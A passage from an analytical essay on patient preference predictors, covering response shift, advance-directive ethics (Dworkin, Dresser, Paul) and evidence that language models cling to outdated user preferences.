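The higher error rates could reflect random answers, which no model can predict, rather than a change of values. But errors in the unstable group also became more frequent the further the models got from the session they had been trained on, and this trend was statistically significant for three of the four training sessions. Steady noise wouldn't explain the trend, because it would make a model equally inaccurate throughout.

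Keswani and colleagues argue that the changed answers were more than random noise, because people changed more often on comparisons they found difficult and when they weighed more of the facts. This argument isn't decisive, because noise would also be most common in hard cases. Someone who finds two patients almost equally deserving can change their answer after a trivial lapse of attention. Doctors would probably want a preference predictor most in hard cases too, so the 20% figure may be a better guide than the 6%.

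The choices also didn't show why participants' decision-making changed. As the sessions went on, the more consistent participants relied increasingly on whichever fact mattered most to them. They may have taken a shortcut because they were tired, or practice may have taught them what they cared about. A designer would want to ignore the first kind of change and learn from the second, but both produce the same pattern of choices. Keswani and colleagues see this as a fundamental limit on learning preferences from choices alone.

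Their participants were laypeople judging hypothetical strangers over about two weeks at most. None of them was deciding about their own care, and few can have been through anything in that time that would change their values. The study is therefore better evidence of how noisy such answers are than of how often seriously ill patients change their values. Patients might be more consistent about their own treatment because they care more about it, or less consistent because they are in pain or sedated. Clinical use is not remote, though, since one of the researchers, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, founded and owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors.

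### Response shift

Choosing between two kidney patients is the same task every time, but a question such as "How good is your quality of life?" can come to mean something different to the person answering it. Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz called this response shift and gave the standard working definition in 1999. It is a change in the meaning of someone's self-evaluation because their internal standards have changed (recalibration), because the importance they give to different parts of life has changed (reprioritisation), or because they have redefined the thing they are rating (reconceptualisation). This kind of recalibration is unrelated to model recalibration, which adjusts a model's predicted probabilities.

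*Response shifting* (Schick-Makaroff, Davey and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 interview studies that illustrate all three. In a study of stem cell transplant recipients, 54% had changed their idea of what counts as a good quality of life. Some called theirs good "for their age" or considering what they had been through, which is recalibration. In the same study, 57% described reprioritisation. Work, money, their appearance and a tidy house mattered less than before the transplant, and family and friends mattered more.

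The clearest example of reconceptualisation comes from people on dialysis. At first they described a good life as thriving. As their health declined, they came to think of it as surviving. Eventually some found that life on dialysis no longer met even that standard, and decided to stop treatment and die.

Of the three, only reprioritisation is clearly a change of values. A transplant patient whose health rating rises from 5 to 7 because she now compares herself with sicker people may still want the same things. Reconceptualisation is harder to classify, and the interviewers often struggled to separate it from reprioritisation. According to *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods* (2023), researchers disagree about whether the three are causes of response shift or ways it comes about.

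An unchanged rating can also mislead. In one of the interview studies, men treated for prostate cancer readily described urinary, bowel and sexual problems when asked directly, but left these problems out when rating their health because they did not consider them part of it. A model that used only the ratings would miss problems that might matter a great deal to the men's next treatment decision.

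It is also hard to tell a changed standard from a real improvement. A technician can check a thermometer against one of known accuracy, but, as *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (2021) points out, people rating themselves have only their own standard. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* (2013) describes patients recovering from surgery who reported no improvement in their quality of life. Their lives may not have improved, or they may have begun to expect more.

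The same doubt affects what we can learn from people who have lived through what Stephan feared. Amputees who rate their lives highly may have found ways to do what they enjoy, in which case his old posts were a poor forecast. But they may instead have come to expect less, and then his forecast may have been fairly accurate by the standards he held when he wrote it.

### How researchers test for response shift

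Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, reviewed 150 studies and described the main methods. In one, patients name the five areas of life that matter most to them and divide 100 points among them, then do it again later. Moving points between the same areas suggests reprioritisation, while naming different areas suggests reconceptualisation. In another, patients rate the same written description of an imaginary person's health on two dates. The description hasn't changed, so any difference comes from the rater, but it may still be noise. When researchers tried this with people who had psoriasis, the ratings changed in no consistent direction, and having participants think aloud did not reveal why.

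Other researchers use structural equation models to test whether the answers to different questions are related in the same way on both dates. If patients' mobility scores are less closely related to their overall quality of life on the second date than on the first, mobility may have become less important to them.

The most common method is the then-test, which 82 of the studies used. At follow-up, patients rate how they are now, and then rate again how they were at the start. A patient who has learned during chemotherapy how severe exhaustion can be may now rate her initial tiredness lower than she did at the time. Researchers treat the difference between her original and revised ratings as recalibration.

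Of the studies, 87% found some response shift, but only 16% of the 4,868 effects they examined showed one. This is the "changed at least once" problem again, since the average study examined more than 30 effects and so had many chances to find a shift. Where researchers found recalibration, it was typically small, about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. The then-test detected it in 39% of tests and structural equation models in 16%, so the result may depend as much on the method as on the patients.

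One weakness of the then-test is that it depends on memory. McPhail and Haines (2010), in *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change*, illustrate this with an imaginary patient, Bill, who sees his doctor six months after prostate surgery. Bill rates his current health at 5 out of 10. He now thinks his health six months ago deserved a 9, and he believes he rated it a 6 at the time. His file shows that he rated it a 3, partly because of an anxiety he has since forgotten.

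Bill has improved by 2 points if we compare the two ratings he made at the time, but declined by 4 if we compare his current rating with the rating he now gives his earlier state. McPhail and Haines propose correcting the second figure for his error in remembering his original rating. He remembered it as 3 points higher than it was, so the corrected decline is 1 point.

One study followed 101 older patients in a Brisbane hospital, half of whom stayed for at least 38 days. On admission, they rated their health at 63 out of 100 on average. Before going home, they re-rated their health at admission and gave it an average of 46. Most of that gap seems to reflect faulty memory rather than a change of standards, because when patients were asked to recall their original rating, their average guess was 47.5. For 83% of patients, the change they perceived in a related score from the same questionnaire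 differed meaningfully from the change in their original ratings. Correcting for memory reduced this to 8%.

The correction makes some of that agreement automatic. The corrected figure equals the change in the original ratings plus the difference between the patient's guess at her old answer and her hindsight rating. Patients gave the guess and the hindsight rating one after the other on the same questionnaire, and anyone who gave the same answer to both would show perfect agreement. So the result fits bad memory, but it also fits patients who saw no difference between two very similar questions.

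Interviews suggest that both memory and interpretation cause problems with the then-test. In *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* (2015), Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues asked 24 cancer patients in Amsterdam to think aloud as they answered seven questions before radiotherapy and again at the end of it. At the end, the patients also took a then-test. They referred to the same period as they had the first time, and described it in the same way, in only 60 of 162 then-test answers.

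One woman with colorectal cancer first said that she worried "very much", and in the then-test said "a little". Her first answer was about discovering the tumour, before her diagnosis, and her second was about the weeks after the diagnosis. Her then-test score would suggest that her standards had changed, when she was describing two different periods. The sample was small and the researchers' criteria were strict, but a score alone probably could not have revealed her mistake.

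### What to ask, and when

A designer who wants to separate noise from change should ask each question at least twice within a few days, and then again after an event that might change the answer, such as a new diagnosis or a hospital stay. The first pair of answers measures the noise. Let d be the share of patients who disagree with themselves over those few days, and D the share who give a different answer after the event. For a yes-or-no question, if the error rate stays the same, the share who have really changed is

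c = (D − d) / (1 − 2d).

Of the cancer patients who were asked again after a month, 19% gave a different answer (D). If patients misreported their preferences 10% of the time, misreporting alone would produce different answers in 18% of them (d), and only about 2% would really have changed their preferences. If they misreported 5% of the time, about 12% would really have changed. Without a short retest to estimate the rate of misreporting, we can't tell from this study whether there was almost no change or a good deal of it.

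Asking more than once also helps with individual patients. Suppose a woman has refused resuscitation so consistently that her earlier preference is not in doubt, 10% of patients like her change their minds after a heart attack, and 10% of answers are wrong. If she says yes to resuscitation after her heart attack, the chance that she has really changed her mind is only 50%, because a true change and a mistaken answer were equally likely. If she says yes again a few days later, the chance rises to 90%.

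That calculation assumes her mistakes are independent. If she remembers Monday's answer and repeats it on Thursday, the second answer adds little. If she thinks resuscitation nearly always works, she may give the same mistaken answer every time. If she is temporarily frightened or exhausted, several answers in one week will all reflect that. Older people who had just been in hospital wanted less treatment for a while and then largely returned to their earlier answers, so a designer should schedule another round of questions some months after a hospital stay.

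Recording the patient's reasons can expose some of these problems. Van der Kluit and colleagues asked seven of their patients why their answers had changed between interviews. Etkind and colleagues found in interviews that family support, slow recovery and long-term goals tended to keep preferences stable. They also found that having several important preferences at once made people change which one they ranked first, but not how important they rated each one.

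The reasons people give are also imperfect evidence. Keswani and colleagues' most consistent participants said they had considered more facts than their choices suggested. In one of the interview studies that Schick-Makaroff and colleagues reviewed, some stroke patients used different words for the same problem at different times. A language model trained on their words could misclassify a new description of the same problem as a new concern. A clinician who hears an unexpected answer can ask what the patient means, which is one reason to collect explanations in conversation, not only through a form.

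Even good documentation of a change doesn't settle whether the new preference should override the old one, but the patient's reasons at least show what has changed. If someone had asked Stephan about amputation after Anya's birth, his reasons might have shown whether his values had changed or only his idea of life after an amputation. His old posts do contain one useful reason, his dread of being immobile, so Marta can at least ask Emily whether he still thought losing a foot would leave him unable to walk.

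## Which of a patient's preferences a model should represent

Mrs Black once decided that she did not want life-prolonging treatment if she could no longer recognise her friends and family. She now has dementia and does not recognise them, but she is happy and wants to be treated. In *Whose Preferences?* (2020), the philosopher L. A. Paul uses this case to ask whether the earlier or the present Mrs Black should decide.

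Suppose that Mrs Black catches pneumonia, that antibiotics would probably cure it, and that her doctors have a model that predicts patients' preferences. Nobody can judge whether its prediction is right or out of date without knowing which preference it is supposed to match. There are at least four candidates. The model could match her preference when she was last able to decide, which was to refuse treatment, or the one she expresses now, which is to accept it. It could also match the preference a patient would form after adapting to a condition. Mrs Black has already adapted, so the answer is again to accept, but a model that predicted her contentment would have given that answer even on the day she decided to refuse. Or the model could match the considered values behind her preferences, in which case the answer depends on why she refused.

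Earp and colleagues want their P4 to represent what the patient preferred and valued when last autonomous. They also agree with Schwan, a commentator, that it should look for treatments that fit the patient's deeper values, even where the patient would have chosen differently. For example, if a patient had refused intravenous drugs because of a morbid fear of needles, they would not want a P4 to repeat that refusal.

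Whichever of her preferences a model should represent, it would be wrong to report that "Mrs Black does not want treatment". People who would withhold the antibiotics think her earlier refusal still binds her doctors, not that she still holds it. So the frozen-self problem can arise even when it is right to follow the old preference, because a present-tense report hides the conflict from the people who have to resolve it.

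### Dworkin's case for the earlier decision

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known argument for following the earlier decision. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) asks why we respect people's choices even when we think they are bad for them. He rejects the answer that people usually know their own interests best, because we also respect choices that people themselves believe to be against their interests. We let people smoke even when they wish they didn't, and we let a patient turn down treatment so that someone else can have it. The answer he rejects would give little weight to Mrs Black's refusal, since she had never lived with dementia when she made it.

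Dworkin thinks the point of autonomy is to let people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. He calls this the integrity view. Someone who decides how doctors should treat her if she develops dementia is making this kind of judgment about her life as a whole. Dworkin calls her right to have that decision respected later "precedent autonomy".

Dworkin supports this view with the case of a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later asks for one. If the man begs for a transfusion while his mind is sound, Dworkin thinks doctors should give it to him, even if they are confident that he will be appalled the next day. If he begs for one because an accident has deranged him, and would be appalled once he recovered, Dworkin thinks that giving it would violate his autonomy. The man wants the blood and would regret it in both cases,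 but Dworkin concludes that a deranged man has lost the capacity to change his mind in a way that counts. In Dworkin's view, a patient with serious dementia has lost it too, so her earlier refusal still holds.

This comparison shows that future regret isn't enough to override a present wish, but it doesn't show that incapacity is enough, because the deranged man is incapacitated and will also regret the transfusion. Mrs Black will never recover, so she will never regret being treated. Someone could consistently withhold the blood, for the sake of the man who will come to his senses, and still give Mrs Black her antibiotics. Dworkin would reply that the man's regret matters only as confirmation that he had not changed his mind while he was competent. The case allows that reading but doesn't require it.

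Dworkin later argued that concern for the patient's welfare leads to the same conclusion. Carter (2022) explains in *Advance Directives* that Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, which we satisfy by enjoying things, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. A patient with advanced dementia can still enjoy her days, but on Dworkin's account she can no longer form an opinion about her critical interests, so the last opinion she formed still defines them.

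He called the consequences "austere" and allowed that we might be unable to deny treatment to a patient who pleads for it. But he thought that treating her would violate her autonomy, whatever other reasons we had for doing it.

Dworkin's argument may not apply to Mrs Black. Persad (2020), in *Advance Directives and Transformative Experience*, points out that Dworkin was writing about severe dementia, whereas Mrs Black is in the middle stages and can still say what she wants. Dworkin himself thought that people with mild dementia keep their right to make decisions if their choices are reasonably stable and continuous with their earlier lives.

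Dworkin also set a limit that matters more for predictive models. He insisted that precedent autonomy requires evidence that the patient actually made a past decision with her present circumstances in mind. Showing that refusing treatment would fit her habits and character is not enough. Such a guess can help others judge what is good for her, but in his view it has no authority as her own choice. A P4's prediction is a guess of this kind, however accurate. Anyone who uses Dworkin to defend following a P4 would have to explain why an inferred decision deserves the respect he reserved for a real one.

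### Dresser's case for the present patient

In the same year, the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser criticized courts and legislatures for relying on past preferences and assuming that a patient would still want what she once wanted. She argued in *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients* (1986) that people revise their goals and their idea of a life worth living as their health fails. A patient who has lost capacity cannot update her decisions to reflect these changes, as a competent patient can, so her old instructions may no longer serve her. Dresser proposed that decision-makers instead assess the patient's "present best interests".

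One of her examples is Earle Spring, a 78-year-old nursing home resident who was senile but fully conscious and needed dialysis to survive. He sometimes resisted it physically, and staff had to sedate him heavily. Doctors testified that he could live another five years with treatment. His wife and son said he would have wanted to stop, and in 1980 the highest court in Massachusetts allowed it. The judges cited no clear evidence of what Spring had wanted when competent, and they noted that he had gone along with dialysis while apparently still competent. According to press reports, his nurses said he had told them he wanted to live.

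Dworkin also mentions the Spring case, and he and Dresser agree more than their reputations suggest. The family had argued that Spring had been vigorous and loved physical activity, so he would not want to live without it. Dworkin considered this speculation about Spring's character, not a decision Spring had made. Dresser thought it also distracted the court from Spring as he was then. A P4 trained on Spring's letters would have produced the same sort of argument, perhaps with an estimated probability.

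Dresser's standard requires doctors and relatives to work out how each option would affect the patient, rather than simply replace the old preference with the latest one. A course of antibiotics would be a small burden on Mrs Black and let her go on enjoying her life, so they should give it. If she needed dialysis and fought it as Spring did, the answer would be less clear, even if she said she wanted to live. A model built to support this standard would need information about how she eats and sleeps, what frightens her and whom she likes to sit with, and her old emails would be of little use.

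Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, later argued that people can underestimate how well they would adapt to dementia, as they can with other illnesses and disabilities. Carers and medical experts report that patients with dementia often do adapt. A healthy person who refuses treatment in advance may therefore be acting on a mistake. Dresser concludes only that directives should have limits when following them would end a life the patient still enjoys.

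The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska takes a position between these two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she separates the ability to value things from the ability to act on those values in a complicated world. A patient with mid-stage Alzheimer's disease may be too confused to run her own life, yet still care about her family or believe in helping others. Jaworska thinks those values should guide the patient's care, with a surrogate supplying the reasoning she can no longer do. On this view, if Mrs Black values the company around her rather than merely enjoying it, her present values outrank her earlier refusal.

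Carter goes further and would overrule a directive in simple cases like this one, where a painless treatment would save a contented patient, because the patient's settled dispositions show what she authentically prefers. Carter also disputes the idea that a good life must stay true to one plan. At eighteen, Carter sang in a band and was certain that life would be incomplete without a chance at a music career. Years later, Carter no longer believed this, partly from having become able to hear how bad the band was. The example supports treating Mrs Black less than it seems to, because Carter's view changed through reflection, whereas Mrs Black may not remember that she ever refused treatment.

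### When there is no single preference to predict

Dworkin and Dresser disagree about which preference should count. Paul doubts that there is any neutral standpoint from which to choose. She calls an experience transformative if a person cannot know what it will be like before having it and it changes some of what that person cares about most. Her examples include having a first child, fighting in a war and losing a loved one. She accepts that dementia can also be transformative.

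When Mrs Black refused treatment, she could not imagine the life she has now, and now that she is living it, she has the opposite preference. Sometimes a deeper preference resolves a conflict, as when a smoker wants a cigarette but wants even more to quit. Paul argues that Mrs Black has no deeper preference that stayed constant through the change and could reconcile her earlier and later preferences, so there is "no temporally neutral fact" about what she prefers, only what she preferred before the change and what she prefers after it.

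If that is right, developers can't fix the problem by collecting more data. More interviews can help when a person has one preference and reports it unreliably, but for Mrs Black they would only measure two conflicting preferences more precisely. Developers would have to attach a date to every prediction and leave the choice between dates to someone else.

Persad thinks this is premature. Some dementias are reversible, and people who have recovered from one could tell others what it was like, so the experience may not be as unimaginable as Paul suggests. He also worries that if doctors stopped honouring directives, someone who dreads living with dementia might choose assisted death while still competent, and so die earlier than if she could rely on her directive. That is a reason to keep some directives binding even if the later patient would be content, but it doesn't apply to a patient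 who never made one.

The dispute also depends on whether Mrs Black is still the same person. Dworkin believed that personal identity survives even the most serious dementia, and he conceded that many of his arguments would fail if it did not. Persad, by contrast, argues that even if dementia produced a new person, the earlier one would keep rights over her body and the new person's claim to it would be weaker, though few of Mrs Black's relatives are likely to find this persuasive.

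### Adaptation and the reasons for a refusal

Mrs Black may have refused treatment because she expected to be lonely and frightened among people who seemed like strangers. If so, she was wrong, and her wish to avoid a miserable life now counts in favour of treatment. Or she may not have wanted her life to end in such a state, however pleasant it turned out to be. In that case, her contentment is no evidence against her refusal, because she wasn't predicting that she would be unhappy.

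Dresser's evidence about poor forecasting is therefore strong against a refusal based on how the patient expected to feel, but nearly irrelevant to one based on an ideal. Similarly, an appeal to considered values resolves the conflict if Mrs Black was mistaken about how she would feel, but if she was defending an ideal she has since lost, her deeper values are divided between past and present. A model that has learned only that she refused cannot distinguish the two cases.

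If most people who lose a leg are eventually glad to be alive, a model that aims at how patients will feel after adapting would predict acceptance for nearly everyone, including patients who refuse amputation with a clear mind. American law, as Dworkin notes, lets those patients refuse even if they will die. It would be strange if Stephan lost that protection on the day his infection made him confused. The data would also be skewed, since only people who had the operation and survived can report how they adapted to it.

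A surrogate could still use forecasts of adaptation to judge whether Stephan's old dread of immobility rested on a bad guess.

### Bishop's objection

All of this assumes that a model can represent the preference it targets. In *The Problematic "Existence" of Digital Twins* (2024), Bishop objected that the P4's static data would miss a transformation in the patient. Earp and colleagues replied that surrogates' memories are also static and may be older than the P4's data.

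The comparison with surrogates is a good defence against the charge that a P4 would be worse than what hospitals have now. It doesn't show that a P4 could represent a transformation, since the surrogate and the model might both miss it. A surrogate can also reinterpret a patient's past wishes in light of the present, which the word "static" obscures. Mrs Black's daughter may remember the refusal exactly as it was, but she can also see her mother laughing today and reconsider what the refusal was about. Earp and colleagues partly allow for this by saying that surrogates should be able to refine a P4's predictions and that staff should ask incapacitated patients about their current attitudes.

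Recent data also cannot capture a change that was never recorded. If a man came to believe in God in his last lucid week and told only the night nurse, his P4 would stay the same.

Earp and colleagues also contrast the P4 with "rather static advance directives". They hope it could infer the underlying structure of a patient's preferences and apply that structure to new situations. A P4 that did this could respond to a new diagnosis or treatment, but not necessarily to a change in the patient's values. If it applied Mrs Black's old priorities to this week's pneumonia, it would predict that she would refuse treatment.

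The most encouraging evidence they cite is a study of AI agents built from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. The agents reproduced the participants' answers to a social survey about 85% as well as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. This suggests that a model can capture much of what a person thinks at the time of an interview, but the study didn't test how well the model would describe the same person after five years and a serious illness.

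Much of Bishop's objection does not apply if the model's target is the one Earp and colleagues chose, the values a patient held when last autonomous. Nothing that happens to Mrs Black after she loses capacity can then make the prediction wrong, so the objection applies only to changes between the last entry in the data and the loss of capacity. But this defence depends entirely on the choice of target, and Dresser gives reasons for choosing a different one. Pointing out that surrogates have static memories doesn't answer those reasons.

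### When the latest statement is the mistake

In a fluctuating illness, giving too much weight to a patient's latest preferences can be as serious an error as relying too much on past ones. For example, a woman with bipolar disorder might write instructions while well, asking her doctors to treat her during manic episodes even if she objects. If she objects in the next episode, a model that gives most weight to her latest words would predict refusal, even though she wrote the instructions to stop doctors from acting on that refusal.

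Her situation is closer to that of the deranged Jehovah's Witness than to Mrs Black's. She will probably recover, and she can then say whether her doctors did the right thing. After several episodes, they will know what she thought of their decisions in each one, which is better evidence than anyone can have about a permanent change.

Her instructions are a psychiatric advance directive. *Psychiatric Advance Directives and Artificial Intelligence* (Mouchabac, Adrien and colleagues, 2021) explains that such a directive is meant to prevail over what the patient wants later, but that preferences also change for ordinary reasons. The paper treats a preference as a function of time. If P(t) is what the patient prefers now, a directive written earlier, at time t − dt, records P(t − dt), which may differ from P(t). An AI system that infers the preference adds another source of error, because its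 estimate can differ from the real preference even if its data are up to date.

Mouchabac and colleagues also describe how the error could reinforce itself. Suppose the woman is well and decides to stop taking lithium after considering its side effects. Her model, trained on years in which she accepted the drug, predicts that she wants it. Her psychiatrist notices the mismatch, takes it as a sign of relapse and judges that she can't make the decision. Her refusal then looks like a symptom, as will any later refusal. They warn that clinicians could end up permanently rejecting the patient's real preference.

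The obvious precaution is to assess her capacity without showing the assessor the model's prediction. If she has capacity, her present decision stands, whatever the model predicted. Even among psychiatric inpatients, more than half can make their own decisions, so treating every surprising statement as a symptom of illness would mean ignoring many people who are entitled to change their minds.

When the woman with bipolar disorder lacks capacity, what she has consistently asked for while well is a better guide than her most recent remark. Dworkin considers a patient with dementia who becomes lucid at intervals but expresses different, even contradictory, wishes each time. He denies that such a patient is autonomous "periodically", because he takes autonomy to be the capacity to give structure to a continuing life. The woman may well meet that standard. If she has asked for the same thing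 in three well periods over six years, a designer has good reason to give those requests more weight than anything she said while manic.

### Anchors and horizons

The same choice arises for AI systems that advise people who can still decide for themselves. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls it the Anchoring Problem. An adviser built around one user's values can "chase the horizon", adjusting to whatever the user now believes or aspires to, but if it always adjusts, it will follow the user into every lapse and passing mood. It can instead "drop anchor", holding to the values the user started with, but if it never adjusts, it will go on defending ideals that the user has abandoned for good reasons.

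Lang imagines an adviser that keeps two models, one of the user as she is and one of the person she wants to become. If she asks whether to eat the meat a generous host has cooked for her, the adviser looks for the answer most likely to bring her closer to that person. Both models must be open to revision, because her ideals may change too. Lang proposes that the adviser reason with the user, pointing out where her past commitments, present aims and behaviour conflict, and asking whether she has given in to temptation or changed her mind. It should not accept a radical change of direction without an equally radical justification, such as a transformative experience.

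One way to judge a change in a patient's values is by how far she determined it herself. If she talks to people on dialysis, thinks about what she has learned and comes to value extra years more than independence, others should respect the change. They have less reason to respect a change caused by a manic episode or by an app that kept showing her frightening stories. By the same criterion, an adviser can be wrong to prevent a change. If it keeps reminding a patient of what she wrote before she was ill, it may talk her out of a view she was forming herself.

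A change in preferences can be self-determined even if the person didn't choose the event that caused it. Stephan did not choose to have a grandchild, and Persad notes that love at first sight and serious injury are also unchosen. Self-determination depends on what the person did with the experience, such as whether she understood it, could have resisted its influence and stands by the result. Stephan's new sense of purpose would probably pass that test, but Mrs Black's contentment probably wouldn't, since her illness has damaged the abilities she would need to examine it. That weakens the case for treating it as her considered judgment about her life. But her contentment is still a large part of what is good for her now, and Dresser's argument for the antibiotics depends only on that.

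Lang's solution depends on the user being able to respond. Doctors would consult a P4 only after the patient had lost that ability, so any reasoning together would have to happen earlier, while she could still explain which of her old views she had given up and why.

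## How past records fix old values in a model

Seventeen years ago, Stephan wrote online that he would rather be dead than immobile. If Marta goes ahead with her P4, someone will choose that remark as training data, a developer will train the model on it, and Marta will ask the model about his foot and read its prediction. At each stage, people can lose track of when he wrote the remark and why.

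### What gets into the record

The remark was recorded because Stephan was angry and happened to be typing. Nobody wrote down what he later told Emily. Most people leave even less of a record about their medical decisions. In *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024) expect the most relevant material, such as answers to surveys about medical decisions, to be sparse for most individuals.

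Hospital records have gaps too. In *Code Status Documentation Availability and Accuracy Among Emergency Patients with End-stage Disease*, researchers searched the records of 85 patients for a code status, which tells staff whether to attempt resuscitation. They spent up to 15 minutes per patient and found one for only 31. Only 13 of those 31 included notes on the conversation behind the decision. A model could learn from the other 18 what the patient decided, but not whether the reason was a fear, which might have passed, or an ideal.

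In one study covered by the review *Do not attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation decision-making process*, the documented code status disagreed with the patient's stated preference 23.7% of the time, and 40% of the time among patients with an advance directive. Some patients may have changed their minds after staff filled in the form, and staff may have recorded other patients' preferences incorrectly. In either case, a model trained on the forms would learn the wrong preference.

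Stephan last posted five years ago, so a model has nothing to learn from since then. Such gaps aren't random: he stopped because the discussion made him anxious, and other people stop writing because they are too ill or now have someone to talk to. The record may therefore have the least text from the time when a person's values are changing most.

### Training on text without dates

Marchegiani points out that fine-tuning strips the date from a remark. This happens because every passage adjusts the same parameters, the numbers that determine the model's predictions, with no record of which adjustment came from which year. If Stephan complained about his foot in fifty posts and wrote one hopeful message before he went quiet, the complaints would probably influence the model far more than that message.

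Developers have some control over this. In their original proposal, Earp and colleagues suggest training the model more times on medical questionnaires and health records than on less relevant material, such as a purchasing history. A developer could favour recent text in the same way, though that would hardly help Stephan, whose newest post is five years old. The developer would also have to decide how quickly to discount old text, and one rate wouldn't suit every preference. Among the frail people Etkind and colleagues followed, the importance of extending life was much less stable than the importance of comfort.

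In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin asks which emails and posts should count, and from which platforms. There are several reasonable ways to build a P4, and they will give different predictions for the same patient. Sharadin doubts that clinicians could have a principled way to choose between them.

One way to keep the dates is to leave the documents outside the model. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches the person's documents for passages relevant to a question, then gives them to the model along with the question. The passages can include their dates. But *PACMI* (2026) points out that an outdated remark can still be highly relevant to the question, so the search may well return it. A search for Stephan's views on amputation would find his posts about immobility. Even if he had emailed a friend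 about Anya's birth, the search would probably miss that email because it wouldn't be about his legs.

According to *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), tests of language models' memory until recently mostly checked whether a model could recall an old fact, and rarely whether it could tell that the fact no longer held. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested the second ability with 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. The users had everyday preferences, such as whether an assistant should answer with questions or direct advice. Sometimes a life event changed a preference, and the user mentioned the event without stating the new preference. The model then had to choose among five replies, one of which suited the old preference.

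In the main test, all 25 models chose the outdated reply more often than they would have if their errors had been evenly spread. It made up 29% of their wrong answers on average, rather than the expected 25%. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of all questions correctly. Models would fail less often in ordinary use than these scores suggest, because the researchers kept only questions that five models had got wrong without seeing the conversations.

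Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52% to 42% when it received the results of a keyword search of the past conversations instead of the full history. The search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of the questions, while picking the same amount of text at random would have found it for 22.1%. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, did no better when the researchers gave them only the relevant conversations. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 points.

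Stating the change may not be enough either. In *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), another test with simulated users, the system that best tracked changed preferences still relied on outdated ones in about a quarter of cases. These tests involve no patients or medical decisions, but they suggest that if Emily wants a model to take account of Anya's birth, she should write down what it changed for Stephan, not only that it happened.

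### How general training fills the gaps

When a patient's own text doesn't cover a question, a language model will usually answer anyway. The ethicists Georg Starke and Ralf Jox objected that a P4 could default to the view most common in its general training data, even if the patient held the opposite one. Earp and colleagues reply that this is a technical problem. Developers can control how strongly the patient's text counts by choosing how much of the model to retrain and how many times to run it through that text. They accept that only testing can show how well this would work.

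Training the model harder on Stephan's posts, though, would make it less likely to give the average person's answer but more likely to answer as the frightened man he was when he wrote them. Training it more or less on those posts would not give it any information about the missing five years.

A model that answers from its general training may be right by luck. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, imagine a model of the philosopher Derek Parfit that predicts he enjoyed photography, based on the fact that many people like him do. He did enjoy it, but perhaps because of his many trips to photograph Venice. Similarly, a model might predict that Stephan would accept amputation, based on the fact that grandfathers generally want to live. A PPP also makes this sort of group-based guess, but it bases it on a survey, and the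 surrogate knows that the guess is about a group.

General training also gives models leanings, which differ from model to model. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four language models two cases based on notes about patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and the other had chest discomfort. Each model recommended care and rated how aggressive its recommendation was, from 1 to 5. When the case included no patient preferences, GPT-5.2's ratings averaged 3.5, while those of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2. If a P4's answer came mostly from its general training, the advice about Stephan's foot could depend on which company's model the hospital had bought.

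Basu then added a statement from the patient, such as that quality of life mattered more than length of life. He tested twelve such statements, plus a version without any, on two cases and four models, for a total of 104 trials. The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by an average of just 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift. (The paper also gives this as 3% to 7%, which doesn't match its own formula.) For eight of the statements, Basu had predicted whether the rating should go up or down. DeepSeek-R1's ratings always moved in the predicted direction, but Gemini 3 Pro's did only 62.5% of the time.

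A small shift isn't necessarily a mistake. Nobody has established how far a patient's outlook should change the advice about chest discomfort, and some of the statements, such as those about wanting to be involved in decisions, needn't change it at all. The models also rated their own advice, and Basu ran each trial only once. It is more worrying that a model can mention the patient's values and then recommend much the same thing as before. GPT-5.2's ratings moved slightly less when it was told to list the patient's values first. So even if someone typed Stephan's current wishes into the system, Marta couldn't assume from a sympathetic reply that the wishes had affected the recommendation.

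### An old remark in the present tense

Marta might read that "Stephan does not want an amputation", with no sign that the evidence is between five and seventeen years old. Earp and colleagues warn that language models write confidently even when their evidence is weak, and suggest that a P4 could calculate and display its uncertainty. That would help if Stephan's posts contradicted each other. But if he wrote fifty posts in one bad year and they all agree, the model could report high confidence even though the posts only show what he wanted that year.

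The wording of Marta's question also matters. Sharadin notes that details such as punctuation and politeness can substantially change a language model's output. Two doctors who word the question differently could therefore get different predictions about Stephan on the same afternoon, even if he hasn't changed.

Families and doctors may find it hard to set such an answer aside. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues describe a family wondering how Facebook posts from three years ago apply to a decision about dialysis that nobody foresaw. They fear that clinicians would feel bound by the prediction, because courts favour substituted judgment where it is available. They also expect a "successful" algorithm to reproduce patients' mistaken forecasts, such as posts by someone saying they would rather be dead than live with a spinal cord injury. A P4 that perfectly captured Stephan's dread of immobility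 would have the same fault.

Earp and colleagues give an example of a more useful output, in which a P4 explains its prediction by citing an email from June 1990 where a patient, John, said he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate. The date is perhaps the most valuable part, because it prompts John's family to ask what he has said in the decades since. A program that retrieved the email could show them the original, but a model that had only been fine-tuned on it might get the date wrong or invent an email.

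An honest summary of Stephan's case would be that posts written between seventeen and five years ago suggest he would have refused amputation at the time, and that the model has no later evidence.

### Survey answers age too

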